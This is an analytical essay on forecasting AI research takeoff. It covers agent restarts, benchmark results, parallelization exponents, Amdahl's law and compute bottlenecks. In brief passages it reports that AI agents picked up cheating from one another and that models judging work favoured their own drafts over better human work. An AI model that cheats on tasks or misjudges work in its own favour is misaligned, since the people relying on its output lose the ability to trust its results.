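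In principle, developers could do better than any fixed cutoff by stopping only the runs that are going badly. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tests this on coding agents, with a predictor that uses the first 20,000 tokens of a run to decide whether to restart within a total budget of 75,000 tokens. In four settings, its solve rate ranged from 0.66 percentage points lower to 1.98 points higher than restarting the same number of runs at random. The predictor could tell hard tasks from easy ones but could hardly tell good runs from bad runs at the same task. Stopping a run because the task is hard gains little, since the next run will be at the same task.

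### Two meanings of a flat curve

Benchmark averages hide this difference between a bad run and a hard task. Suppose a model's score rises with run length and then stays at 60%. Perhaps every task is within its ability, but any run has a 40% chance of going wrong. Five copies would then solve

1 − 0.4^5 = 99%

of the tasks. Or perhaps the model always solves 60% of the tasks and can never solve the other 40%, in which case five copies still solve 60%. The score curve is the same in both cases, and so is every intermediate mixture. If half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half 30%, the average is again 60%, and five copies solve about 92%.

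The restart formula gives badly wrong answers when a forecaster puts such an average into it. Imagine that on 60% of tasks an agent has a constant completion rate of 1 per hour, and that the rest are impossible. The average success rate after t hours is

0.6 · (1 − e^(−t))

which is 38% after one hour and flattens at 60%. Treating 38% as the chance on every task, the formula predicts that ten one-hour runs will succeed 99% of the time. In fact they solve 60% of the tasks, exactly as one ten-hour run does. The completion rate seems to fall only because the agent solves the possible tasks first and leaves the impossible ones.

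Running each task twice helps to tell the cases apart. If the model has a 60% chance on every task, both runs succeed on 36% of tasks. If it always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, both runs succeed on 60%. Evaluators who already repeat each task, as McFadyen and colleagues did, could report the share of tasks where both runs succeed alongside the average. A few failed runs still aren't enough to tell whether a task is impossible for the model or one it would solve once in a thousand tries.

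In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) explored that range with up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, though 27 attempts would have been enough to repair 99% if every fault had been equally hard for the model. On a set of programming-contest problems, coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% over 10,000 attempts for the small model Gemma-2B, but stayed at zero for every model in the Pythia family.

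When a computer can check the work, repeated attempts could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts by the open model repaired 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, whereas single attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, repaired 26.7% for $51. These models are old, but a company choosing between newer ones can also compare the price of a better model with the price of enough attempts by a worse one, provided that the worse one has some chance of success.

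The same ambiguity affects a common argument for clean restarts. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) argues that an agent does worse when its earlier errors are still in its context. With parameters for SWE-bench, a first attempt has a 76.1% chance of success and a retry in the same context only 11.3%. If a clean restart brought the chance back to 76.1%, three attempts would succeed

1 − 0.239^3 = 98.6%

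of the time, compared with 81.2% for retries in the old context. But the tasks left after a first failure are harder than average. If that accounts for part of the drop from 76.1% to 11.3%, a clean restart won't restore the full 76.1%, and the gain will be smaller.

### Giving agents adequate labour

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), METR researcher Joel Becker makes the best-known argument that many flat scores are misleading. He thinks evaluators often stop agents, or let them stop, long before the agents have used an adequate amount of labour. He defines an adequate amount as enough tokens for performance to level off or, where cost matters, more spending than a person would need for the same task.

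On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a person would probably need a few hours per task, and that time would be worth hundreds of dollars, while agents spend a few dollars at most. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a small language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several GPT-5 models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs scored higher. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine-learning papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Becker expects models from April 2026 to use a larger budget much better than the 2025 models in the original test did.

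Most of these examples are about letting a single agent work for longer. The case for many short runs comes from RE-Bench, where scores kept rising as METR's staff added attempts, though the staff had expected them to level off quickly. Becker grants that the score within a single run usually plateaus. But agents can see their score on most RE-Bench tasks while they work, so a simple program can start several short runs one after another and keep the best result.

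Keeping the best of k runs helps, but the gains shrink quickly as k grows. A commenter on Becker's post expected them to be logarithmic at best, and probably worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the gains do grow more slowly than a logarithm, because each tenfold increase in compute adds less than the one before. On average, the best of 10 runs is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. If the runs differ little, even the best of 1,000 won't be much better than a single run.

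Becker's argument is convincing as a warning about low benchmark scores, particularly where agents spent a hundredth of what a person would cost, but it is weaker as a method for converting AI time into researcher-time. A company that runs a thousand one-hour attempts at the same task and keeps the best gets much less than a thousand times the labour of a single attempt. Becker himself says it is unclear which kinds of task benefit from more tokens, but he suggests large projects that can be divided and experiments that reward trying many cheap options.

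### One long run against two short ones

In November 2026, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) directly compared many short runs with a few long ones. It gave agents 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, including designing an electric aircraft, making a database faster and training a small language model to handle longer texts. Agents can test their work on the cases provided, but the final score comes from hidden cases. A score of 0 represents the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

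For five of the tasks, Cole and colleagues randomly assigned Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either one run with the full time limit or two separate runs with half the limit each. When there were two runs, they submitted the one that did better on the provided cases. They repeated this 48 times for each model and task, for 1,440 runs in total. The two arms used about the same number of agent-hours.

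The single long run beat the pair of short runs by 5.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2 to 7.2. A half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one on average, and choosing the better of two recovered 4.0 of those points. Even when the researchers chose by the hidden score, which no company could do in practice, the pair of short runs lost by 3.4 points. The difference was largest in training the language model, at 13 points. Two tasks ended in a tie, and the short runs won none.

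With continuous scores like these, splitting a budget in two helps only if picking the better of two shorter runs adds more points than the second half of one long run. Slower improvement late in the long run doesn't guarantee this. On the building-design and page-layout tasks, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a full-length run and only 2 in the last quarter, yet splitting lost 7 points on the building task and made no difference on page layout.

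Longer runs also helped on the full set of tasks, though not equally for every model. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the normal time upwards:

| Model | Score at 1/128 of the limit | Score at half the limit | Score at the full limit | Gain from the last doubling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 11.1 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 (7.3 to 12.5) |
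| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 5.6 (2.9 to 8.4) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 4.0 (0.3 to 7.6) |

The Claude models gain more from each doubling as the limit grows, so their scores rise faster on a logarithmic axis instead of saturating. Sol's last doubling adds 4.0 points, about as much as choosing the better of two runs adds in the split test. Splitting might therefore lower Sol's score only slightly, or not at all, across all 26 tasks, although it clearly did worse on the five that the researchers tested.

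In a further test, Opus 5.5 worked on the aircraft design with a limit of 16 hours instead of 8, and its score rose by 10.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 19.3). Neither group of 48 runs came close to its limit. Opus worked for about 2.5 hours with the 8-hour limit and 8.9 hours with the 16-hour limit, where it spaced out its test flights and continued for longer after the last one. The stated limit changes how this model plans, so the apparent ceiling at 8 hours was partly due to the model stopping early. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours under either limit and scored the same.

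This result is weaker evidence against restarts than it looks. A company could have done three or four of the 2.5-hour runs in the 8.9 hours the longer runs took. Choosing the better of two runs gained about 6 points on this task in the split test. If scores follow a bell curve, choosing the best of three or four would gain about 9 to 11 points, roughly as much as running longer did. This estimate is rough because the 6-point figure comes from shorter runs by two different models, and Cole and colleagues didn't test this comparison.

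The benchmark has other limits as evidence for forecasts. Experts selected its tasks partly because frontier agents did badly on them. The split test compared only one run with two, and its longest runs had eight hours, far less than a month. There is also no human curve for these tasks, so the 5.7 points can't be converted into hours of a person's work. The test does show that splitting a run of this length in two wastes labour, even with a fairly good way to choose between the results.

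### Recognizing the best attempt

Extra attempts have no value if nobody can tell which one to use. Brown and colleagues found an extreme case on a set of competition maths problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 98.4% of them, up from 82.9% with 100 attempts. But when the researchers chose the most common answer, or let another model score the candidates, accuracy only rose from 40.5% to 41.4%. (Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, which are more likely in 10,000 attempts.)

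A small error rate in checking is enough to cause a plateau. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts every correct attempt but also a share f of the wrong ones. If the company picks one of the accepted attempts at random, then with many copies the chance that it is correct approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

If 10% of attempts are correct (p), and the check passes every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones (f), then 69% of the attempts that pass are correct. Running a million more copies would not raise this share, because they would add, in the same proportion, both correct attempts and wrong ones that pass.

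Better checks were available on *OWE-Bench* than in that maths experiment, because agents could measure their work on the provided cases. Choosing whichever of eight attempts scored best on those cases raised the score on the hidden cases by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half of the 12.2 points that a perfect choice would have gained. This method captured 71% of the possible gain in physical engineering but only 34% in software, where one attempt in seven passed every available check and then scored zero on the hidden cases.

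The case for using short runs on long projects is strongest when each step can be checked. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins the result. If errors are visible only at the end, a run succeeds 0.8^10 = 10.7% of the time, so each success takes about 93 steps on average. If each step can be checked and only the failures repeated, a success takes 12.5. Large software projects often allow such checks, but research often doesn't, because a poor choice of question may become apparent only after the experiments are over.

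In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge research before anyone carries it out. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. A model must identify the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair.

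The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The intervals extend about 10 percentage points either way, so almost none of the models was clearly better than guessing. In Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

Pairwise accuracy translates directly into the value of a second copy. If the judge picks the better of two results with probability a, and the differences between results are all about the same size, the company keeps a share

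2a − 1

of what a perfect choice would gain. That is 54% at human accuracy and 20% at Fable 5's. On *OWE-Bench*, the provided cases identified the better half-length run 69% of the time, for which the formula gives 38%, but the actual share was about 63%, because most mistakes were between runs that scored almost the same. *TASTE* excludes such close pairs, so its judges' mistakes are more costly.

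Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Those 18 pairs are a tiny sample, but they are more relevant to a company that gives several copies the same research question.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance to judge the proposals. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that the model used few tokens and had no web search. More thinking might improve the judgements, and a company would then have to divide its budget between producing ideas and choosing among them. The objection also applies to the human labels, which record opinions about the proposals rather than the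 results of the experiments.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) finds a related weakness when models judge proposals one at a time. The models approved 91% of the proposals that experts labeled sound, but also 65% of those labeled unsound. If 10% of all proposals were sound, only 13.5% of the approved ones would be. With a more critical prompt, the models rejected 85% of the unsound proposals but also rejected more of the sound ones.

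Models may be even worse judges when one of the candidates is their own. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people. A company that let such a model choose between an agent's draft and an employee's would sometimes discard the better one, and making more drafts wouldn't correct that preference.

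## How much extra copies add to the speed of research

The simplest way to use many AI copies is to run them all on one problem and keep the best result. A hundred researchers at a company can achieve far more than this method would because they work on different problems and build on one another's results. But they rarely make progress a hundred times as fast as one. Takeoff models represent this shortfall with the parallelization exponent λ, which matters a great deal because most of the AI labour in these forecasts comes from extra copies.

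### Why doubling a team doesn't double its speed

A factory that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice the progress, because a second copy of the same discovery is almost worthless. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they do something the others aren't already doing.

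Suppose there are 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher tests one at random without knowing what the others have picked. Ten researchers cover 9.6 different ideas on average and 20 cover 18.2, so doubling a small team nearly doubles its output. But 100 researchers cover 63 ideas and 200 cover 87, a gain of only 37%.

A manager could prevent this duplication by assigning the ideas, but coordination also takes work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) summarizes Brooks's law, which comes from a 1975 book on software projects, as the claim that communication overhead grows with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Companies reduce this overhead by splitting into small groups, but then one group may never hear what another has learned.

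Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, the project can go at most ten times as fast, however many people share the rest. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes this rule, known as Amdahl's law, as a hard limit on what parallel work can achieve. One of the paper's examples of an inherently serial problem is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to fixed rules. A computer generally has to work through the first 999 states to find the thousandth. A larger team can take on a larger project with more work to share, but this doesn't bring the next result any sooner.

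### Where the exponent comes from

Takeoff models combine all these losses in one number, λ. If a company has k times as many researchers, its research speeds up as much as if everyone worked k^λ times as fast. With λ at 1, nothing is lost, and with λ at 0.5, doubling the staff is like making everyone 41% faster. Economists use the same exponent for research in general and call the loss the stepping-on-toes effect.

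Estimates of the exponent vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, which would mean that doubling resources speeds up research by only 15%. They also found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured resources by labour and lower in studies that covered only rich countries. An exponent for a country's whole research sector may also be weak evidence about a single company that can direct its staff.

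Data on AI research suggest the opposite. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so each researcher becomes more productive as others join. More likely, the estimate includes some of the effect of computing power, which was growing at the same time. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting published authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields and company staff who don't publish.

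Forecasters mostly choose values between these extremes. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model used 0.7, and the AI Futures Model uses about 0.5. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6 and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about the value. An exponent of 0.4 is about the lowest proposed in online debates, and the commenter who used it believed it came from studies of software engineering.

The choice matters more as the workforce grows. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On RE-Bench, models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Counting each such run as a researcher's working day gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. For a company with 4,000 human researchers, 20 million would be a 5,000-fold increase:

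| λ | Used or estimated by | 50 times as many researchers are like working faster by a factor of | 5,000 times as many are like working faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sequeira and Neves (average for all research) | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | Harsh penalty in online debate | 4.8 | 30 |
| 0.5 | AI Futures Model | 7.1 | 71 |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden | 10.5 | 166 |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | 15.5 | 388 |
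| 1 | No loss | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1.4 | Ho and Whitfill (average for AI research) | 239 | 151,000 |

Errors in counting the copies also matter less when the exponent is low. The range from 2 million to 200 million researchers is a factor of 100, but at a λ of 0.5 it changes the speed-up by only a factor of 10.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, whether progress accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort. They draw λ separately, and it affects only how fast progress accelerates. If r stays at their median of 1.2, the time software takes to double falls over ten doublings by 29% when λ is 0.6 and by 44% when λ is 1.

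### Three imaginary companies

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland tried to estimate the value of extra AI labour without relying on an exponent. They imagined three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
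| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The different amounts of time stand for different working speeds. AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff work 50 times slower than people. Companies with more time have fewer chips, so that all three have the same total computing power.

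Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is as large in speed as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and even larger in numbers, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times. On this argument, anyone who thinks that having slower, fewer and weaker researchers would greatly hold back a company should expect a large gain from the opposite change. Chan and colleagues make the same point when they suggest that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

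These guesses agree well with Davidson and Houlden's equation, in which labour has an exponent of 0.5 after the discount for parallel work. With a λ of 0.6, the equation gives (50 × 5^0.6)^0.5, or about 11, for the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and (50 × 50^0.6)^0.5, or about 23, for the step to AutomatedCorp, even without counting differences in ability. But this agreement is weak support for either approach, because the equation has the same exponents at every scale and so assumes the symmetry that the thought experiment is meant to establish.

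One commenter objected that SlowCorp struggles mainly because its situation is unfamiliar. It has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish a normal training run in a week. A company that had always faced these limits would have designed training runs that finish in a day and automated more of its experiments. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much. This is a serious objection. SlowCorp's sudden loss of time seems disastrous partly because the company is unprepared, and reversing the change wouldn't turn that part of the loss into a gain.

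Losing staff might also hurt NormalCorp more than gaining staff would help, because the company has already balanced its spending between staff and computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes much difference, since the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without a lack of people bringing research to a stop. Companies also can't hire employees who think 50 times as fast, so they have never been able to balance spending on faster thinking against their other spending.

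Greenblatt and Lifland also ask the reader to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. A company of ordinary human researchers would look to the aliens the way AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the aliens could use the sceptics' arguments to claim that it wouldn't be much faster. To reject the comparison, a sceptic would have to show that extra labour stops being useful near the human level in particular.

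### Fifty times as many or fifty times as fast

Another objection is that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that managing the groups might get harder faster than their number grows. The commenter who raised this thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one.

The reply was that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast. Even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to making them about 5 times as fast (50^0.4). Multiplying this by the 50-fold increase in actual speed gives a total of about 240. So a harsh penalty removes most of the benefit of extra copies but doesn't reduce the benefit of speed. To match a 50-fold increase in speed through numbers alone, a company would need about 17,700 times as many workers (50^(1/0.4)).

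Speed and number of copies are therefore not interchangeable, and multiplying them to get 2,500 human-equivalents overstates the labour. The gain from speed depends on how much thinking each task takes. Greenblatt and Lifland's figures imply that an AI on an H100 does one second's worth of human thinking in a fifth of a second. If tasks took ten times as many tokens, each copy would work at 5 times human speed instead of 50, and the effective labour would fall to a tenth. With a λ of 0.4, losing nine-tenths of the copies would reduce it only to 40% of its original level. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that heavy use of long reasoning could mean fewer and slower AI researchers at first, but expect costs to fall quickly afterwards.

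### Amdahl's law and AI 2027

AI 2027 goes on to much larger speed-ups than these. After reaching 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, its progress multiplier rises to 250 and eventually 2,000. A critic on LessWrong called this a bet against Amdahl's law, because building a model involves many activities besides experiments, such as collecting data, designing tests and managing training runs. If AI speeds up all but 1% of the work, progress can't be more than 100 times as fast. In general, with a share s of the work unchanged and the rest k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

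1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

When s is 1% and k is 1,000, the result is 91. The critic added that engineers often run into this limit when they try to make a system just twice as fast.

Greenblatt replied that this confuses partial automation with speeding up every part of the work. AI 2027's definition of a superhuman AI researcher requires a 30-fold speed-up of the whole job, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck. Even if extra copies were no use for some activities, those activities would still go 30 times as fast, and s would be zero. Greenblatt gives the example of pure mathematics, which needs little computing power. If the thousand best mathematicians each had a billion copies working at 1,000 times human speed, progress should be more than 1,000 times as fast, because every part of the work would speed up.

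In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted this reading of the milestones and withdrew the objection to the speed-up that follows each one. But the broader definition makes the milestones harder to reach, so the critic came to suspect that AI companies would take longer to get there. The critic still doubted that such large speed-ups were possible with a nearly fixed supply of computing power, real-world data and human experts. This doubt seems right for the largest multipliers. Greenblatt notes that AI 2027's systems run at about 100 times human speed by the time the multiplier reaches 1,000, so the remaining factor of 10 has to come from better decisions or more copies.

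Amdahl's law does apply to the superhuman coder, which automates only part of the work. AI 2027 estimates 100 times the coding speed and a multiplier of 5. Under the formula, everything except coding could then take up no more than about 19% of the original time. The share could be larger if the company used its faster coding to run more informative experiments.

Partial automation also needn't hold progress back for long if AI keeps taking over more tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth in their economic model if automation advances fast enough. In one simulation, they automate all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

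### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell's criticism applies even after AI can do every task. With a constant λ, however small, a company can make research as fast as it likes by adding researchers. At a λ of 0.4, 100,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, and another 100,000-fold increase makes it 10,000 times as fast. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A constant λ doesn't fit the example with 100 ideas either, where the effective exponent is about 0.9 when a team grows from 10 to 20 but 0.2 when it grows from 200 to 400.

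Chan and colleagues also warn that the usual equations may fail for very large amounts of research labour. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in a takeoff.

Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which covers everything that helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would count, since engineers could test many changes at once. So would Anthropic's agent teams, software that coordinates many AI agents on a project. Effective research labour is whichever is smaller:

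effective labour = min(L, P)

L is the raw amount of research labour, and P is the most that current parallelization technology can use. Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough that the main constraint was a shortage of researchers. This would explain why historical data show little sign of a ceiling and why we can't use them to work out where it is.

What happens after full automation depends on how fast P rises. If P keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts still hold. If it falls behind that number but rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, an intelligence explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

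A simplified version shows where the boundaries lie. Leave out experiment compute and suppose that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency S, while P grows as S^φ:

growth rate of S = min(S, S^φ)^λ · S^(−d)

If φ (phi) is 1 or more, the ceiling never matters. If φ is below 1, growth accelerates only if φ is greater than d/λ. With Chan and colleagues' averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for d, d/λ is 0.72, so each doubling of software efficiency would have to raise the ceiling by more than 65% for growth to accelerate. Growth is steady if φ is exactly 0.72 and slows if φ is lower.

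Chan and colleagues calculate that, with the same averages and no ceiling, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly a year and a half. If a company can use at most 32 times its initial AI workforce, the first five doublings have the same effect as they would without a ceiling, and progress becomes 3.9 times as fast. After that, extra copies contribute nothing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress returns to roughly its original pace two doublings later. A company could therefore see rapid acceleration for months and still be close to the limit.

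### Copies that think alike

It is hard to judge from human teams where the ceiling lies for AI researchers. Copies of one model share the same biases, so they tend to overlook the same possibilities. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Errors can also spread between AI agents, so their mistakes aren't independent. In November 2026, Sumer Vaid found in experiments that AI agents picked up cheating from one another.

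But AI copies should be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything existing copies have learned, without years of training, and copies can share code and experiment logs directly. Davidson and Houlden guess that better communication, perhaps by sharing internal states instead of words, could eventually make learning 3 to 10 times as efficient. Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI will raise the ceiling on research speed once, by a large amount. Developers might later train copies to think differently, which would further reduce duplicated work. A fast-growing AI workforce could still reach the higher ceiling.

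AI companies already use very large teams of agents. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result in mathematics, a total of about 880,000 agent-hours. To measure what the extra agents add, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. Researchers could see at what group size the agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination software changes that size.

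Such an experiment has to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. If 100 agents find only ten times as many improvements in a day as one agent does, they may have duplicated each other's work or used up the easy improvements. Comparing 100 agents working for one day with 10 agents working for ten days would help, because the total effort is the same. The full paper also suggests studying past NanoGPT improvements to see which depended on earlier ones. A larger team could have found independent improvements at the same time, but would still have had to find dependent ones one after another.

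## Experiments and research judgement as limits on what thinking can replace

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments. They have an idea, train a small model to test it, study the result and revise the idea. Using more AI copies, or copies that think faster, speeds up only part of this cycle, because the company has a limited number of chips for experiments.

Suppose the chips can run 100 experiments a month. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as human researchers does a month of their thinking in three days, and in that time the chips finish only ten experiments. A forecaster can count ten researcher-months of labour per calendar month, but progress is ten times as fast only if the AI learns as much from ten experiments as people learned from 100.

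### Thirty times the speed on the same chips

AI 2027's estimate that working 30 times as fast makes progress about 7 times as fast rests on two informal polls. On Twitter, 185 people said how much faster their research would go with ten times the compute, and the median answer was towards the upper end of a range from 1.2 to 2 times. On Slack, six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18 times. With a tenth of their compute, these six said they would work at a median of 60% of normal speed, with answers from 20% to 100%.

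Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that research at leading AI companies depends more on compute than the work of those six people does, so they lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 22%. Researchers who work 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per unit of working time, so progress is 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 times as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7.

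They give no formula for the 22%. If speed is a power of compute, a speed of 40% with a tenth of the compute implies an exponent of 0.4. Speed with a thirtieth of the compute would then be 26%, which makes progress 7.7 times as fast. The lower figure of 22% makes sense if each further cut in compute slows research more than the last. The six researchers' answers suggest this, since they expected to gain only 18% from ten times the compute but to lose 40% with a tenth of it.

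The uncertainty in the 40% matters far more. With the poll's median of 60% instead, the same power law gives a 14-fold speed-up. The lowest of the six answers gives a 2.8-fold speed-up and the highest gives a 30-fold one.

Having fewer chips also isn't quite the same as thinking faster. If an experiment needs one chip for a day, a researcher who has lost most of the company's chips still gets the result a day later, but one who thinks 30 times as fast has to wait through a month's worth of thinking time. The polls were about having less compute, so 7 may be too high for research in which each experiment depends on the last.

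Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed ways abundant AI labour could save compute. AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs beforehand, stop it once the outcome is clear, or find a smaller version that answers the same question. They could also concentrate the chips on one project at a time. Today, giving a project all of the chips instead of 20% might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With very fast coders, it might be 5 times as fast. Multiplying such guesses gave a total speed-up of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher, compared with 26 from the method based on polls. They found 417 implausibly high and used 25.

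### Whether labour can make up for compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, companies raise their ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The ρ in the AI Futures Model equals 1 − 1/σ. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the two inputs are complements, so research on fixed compute has a maximum speed.

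Epoch AI makes the case for a low maximum speed-up, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs to answer it. A 2014 study of American factories by Oberfield and Raval estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. If AI research is similar and both inputs have equal weight, research on fixed compute can never become more than about 6 times as fast. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

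The table shows how much faster research would go on the same chips, with equal weights and after any discount for parallel work:

| ρ | 30 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 4.1 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 4.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 5.5 | 32 | No limit |

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that factories are a good guide. The economic studies often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while a takeoff could raise it by a factor of thousands. They count additional workers, but not workers who are smarter or think faster. Most also look at short periods, before companies have time to reorganise. Estimates of ρ over longer periods are closer to 0, perhaps because companies invent new methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might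 do that within weeks.

Another argument, specific to AI, is that research needs experiments rather than chips as such, and better software lets the same chips run more experiments. This argument fails if, as a sceptic can reply, the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which grow as fast as software improves. But over the past decade the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world's chips can run fewer experiments of that size, and progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a strict limit, even if growing research staffs made up for the shortage, because that would also be labour replacing compute.

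Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, a range that includes the AI Futures Model's −0.155. It argues this partly on the grounds that a lower ρ would imply an implausibly low maximum speed. This argument is weak because the maximum speed is itself in dispute, and Forethought bases its view of it on thinking through examples and talking to AI researchers. Within this range, the choice of ρ makes little difference at 30 times the labour but a large difference at 1,000 times.

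*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses data from AI companies instead of factories, examining how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute as relative prices changed. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies shifted strongly towards it, which suggests that the two are substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 2.6. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, because frontier models grew. The companies hardly economised on these experiments, so σ is about zero when they are counted instead of raw compute.

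The answer therefore depends on which of these units matters for research, and the data don't show which one does. Figures for research compute and wages are also patchy. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. More cheaply, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

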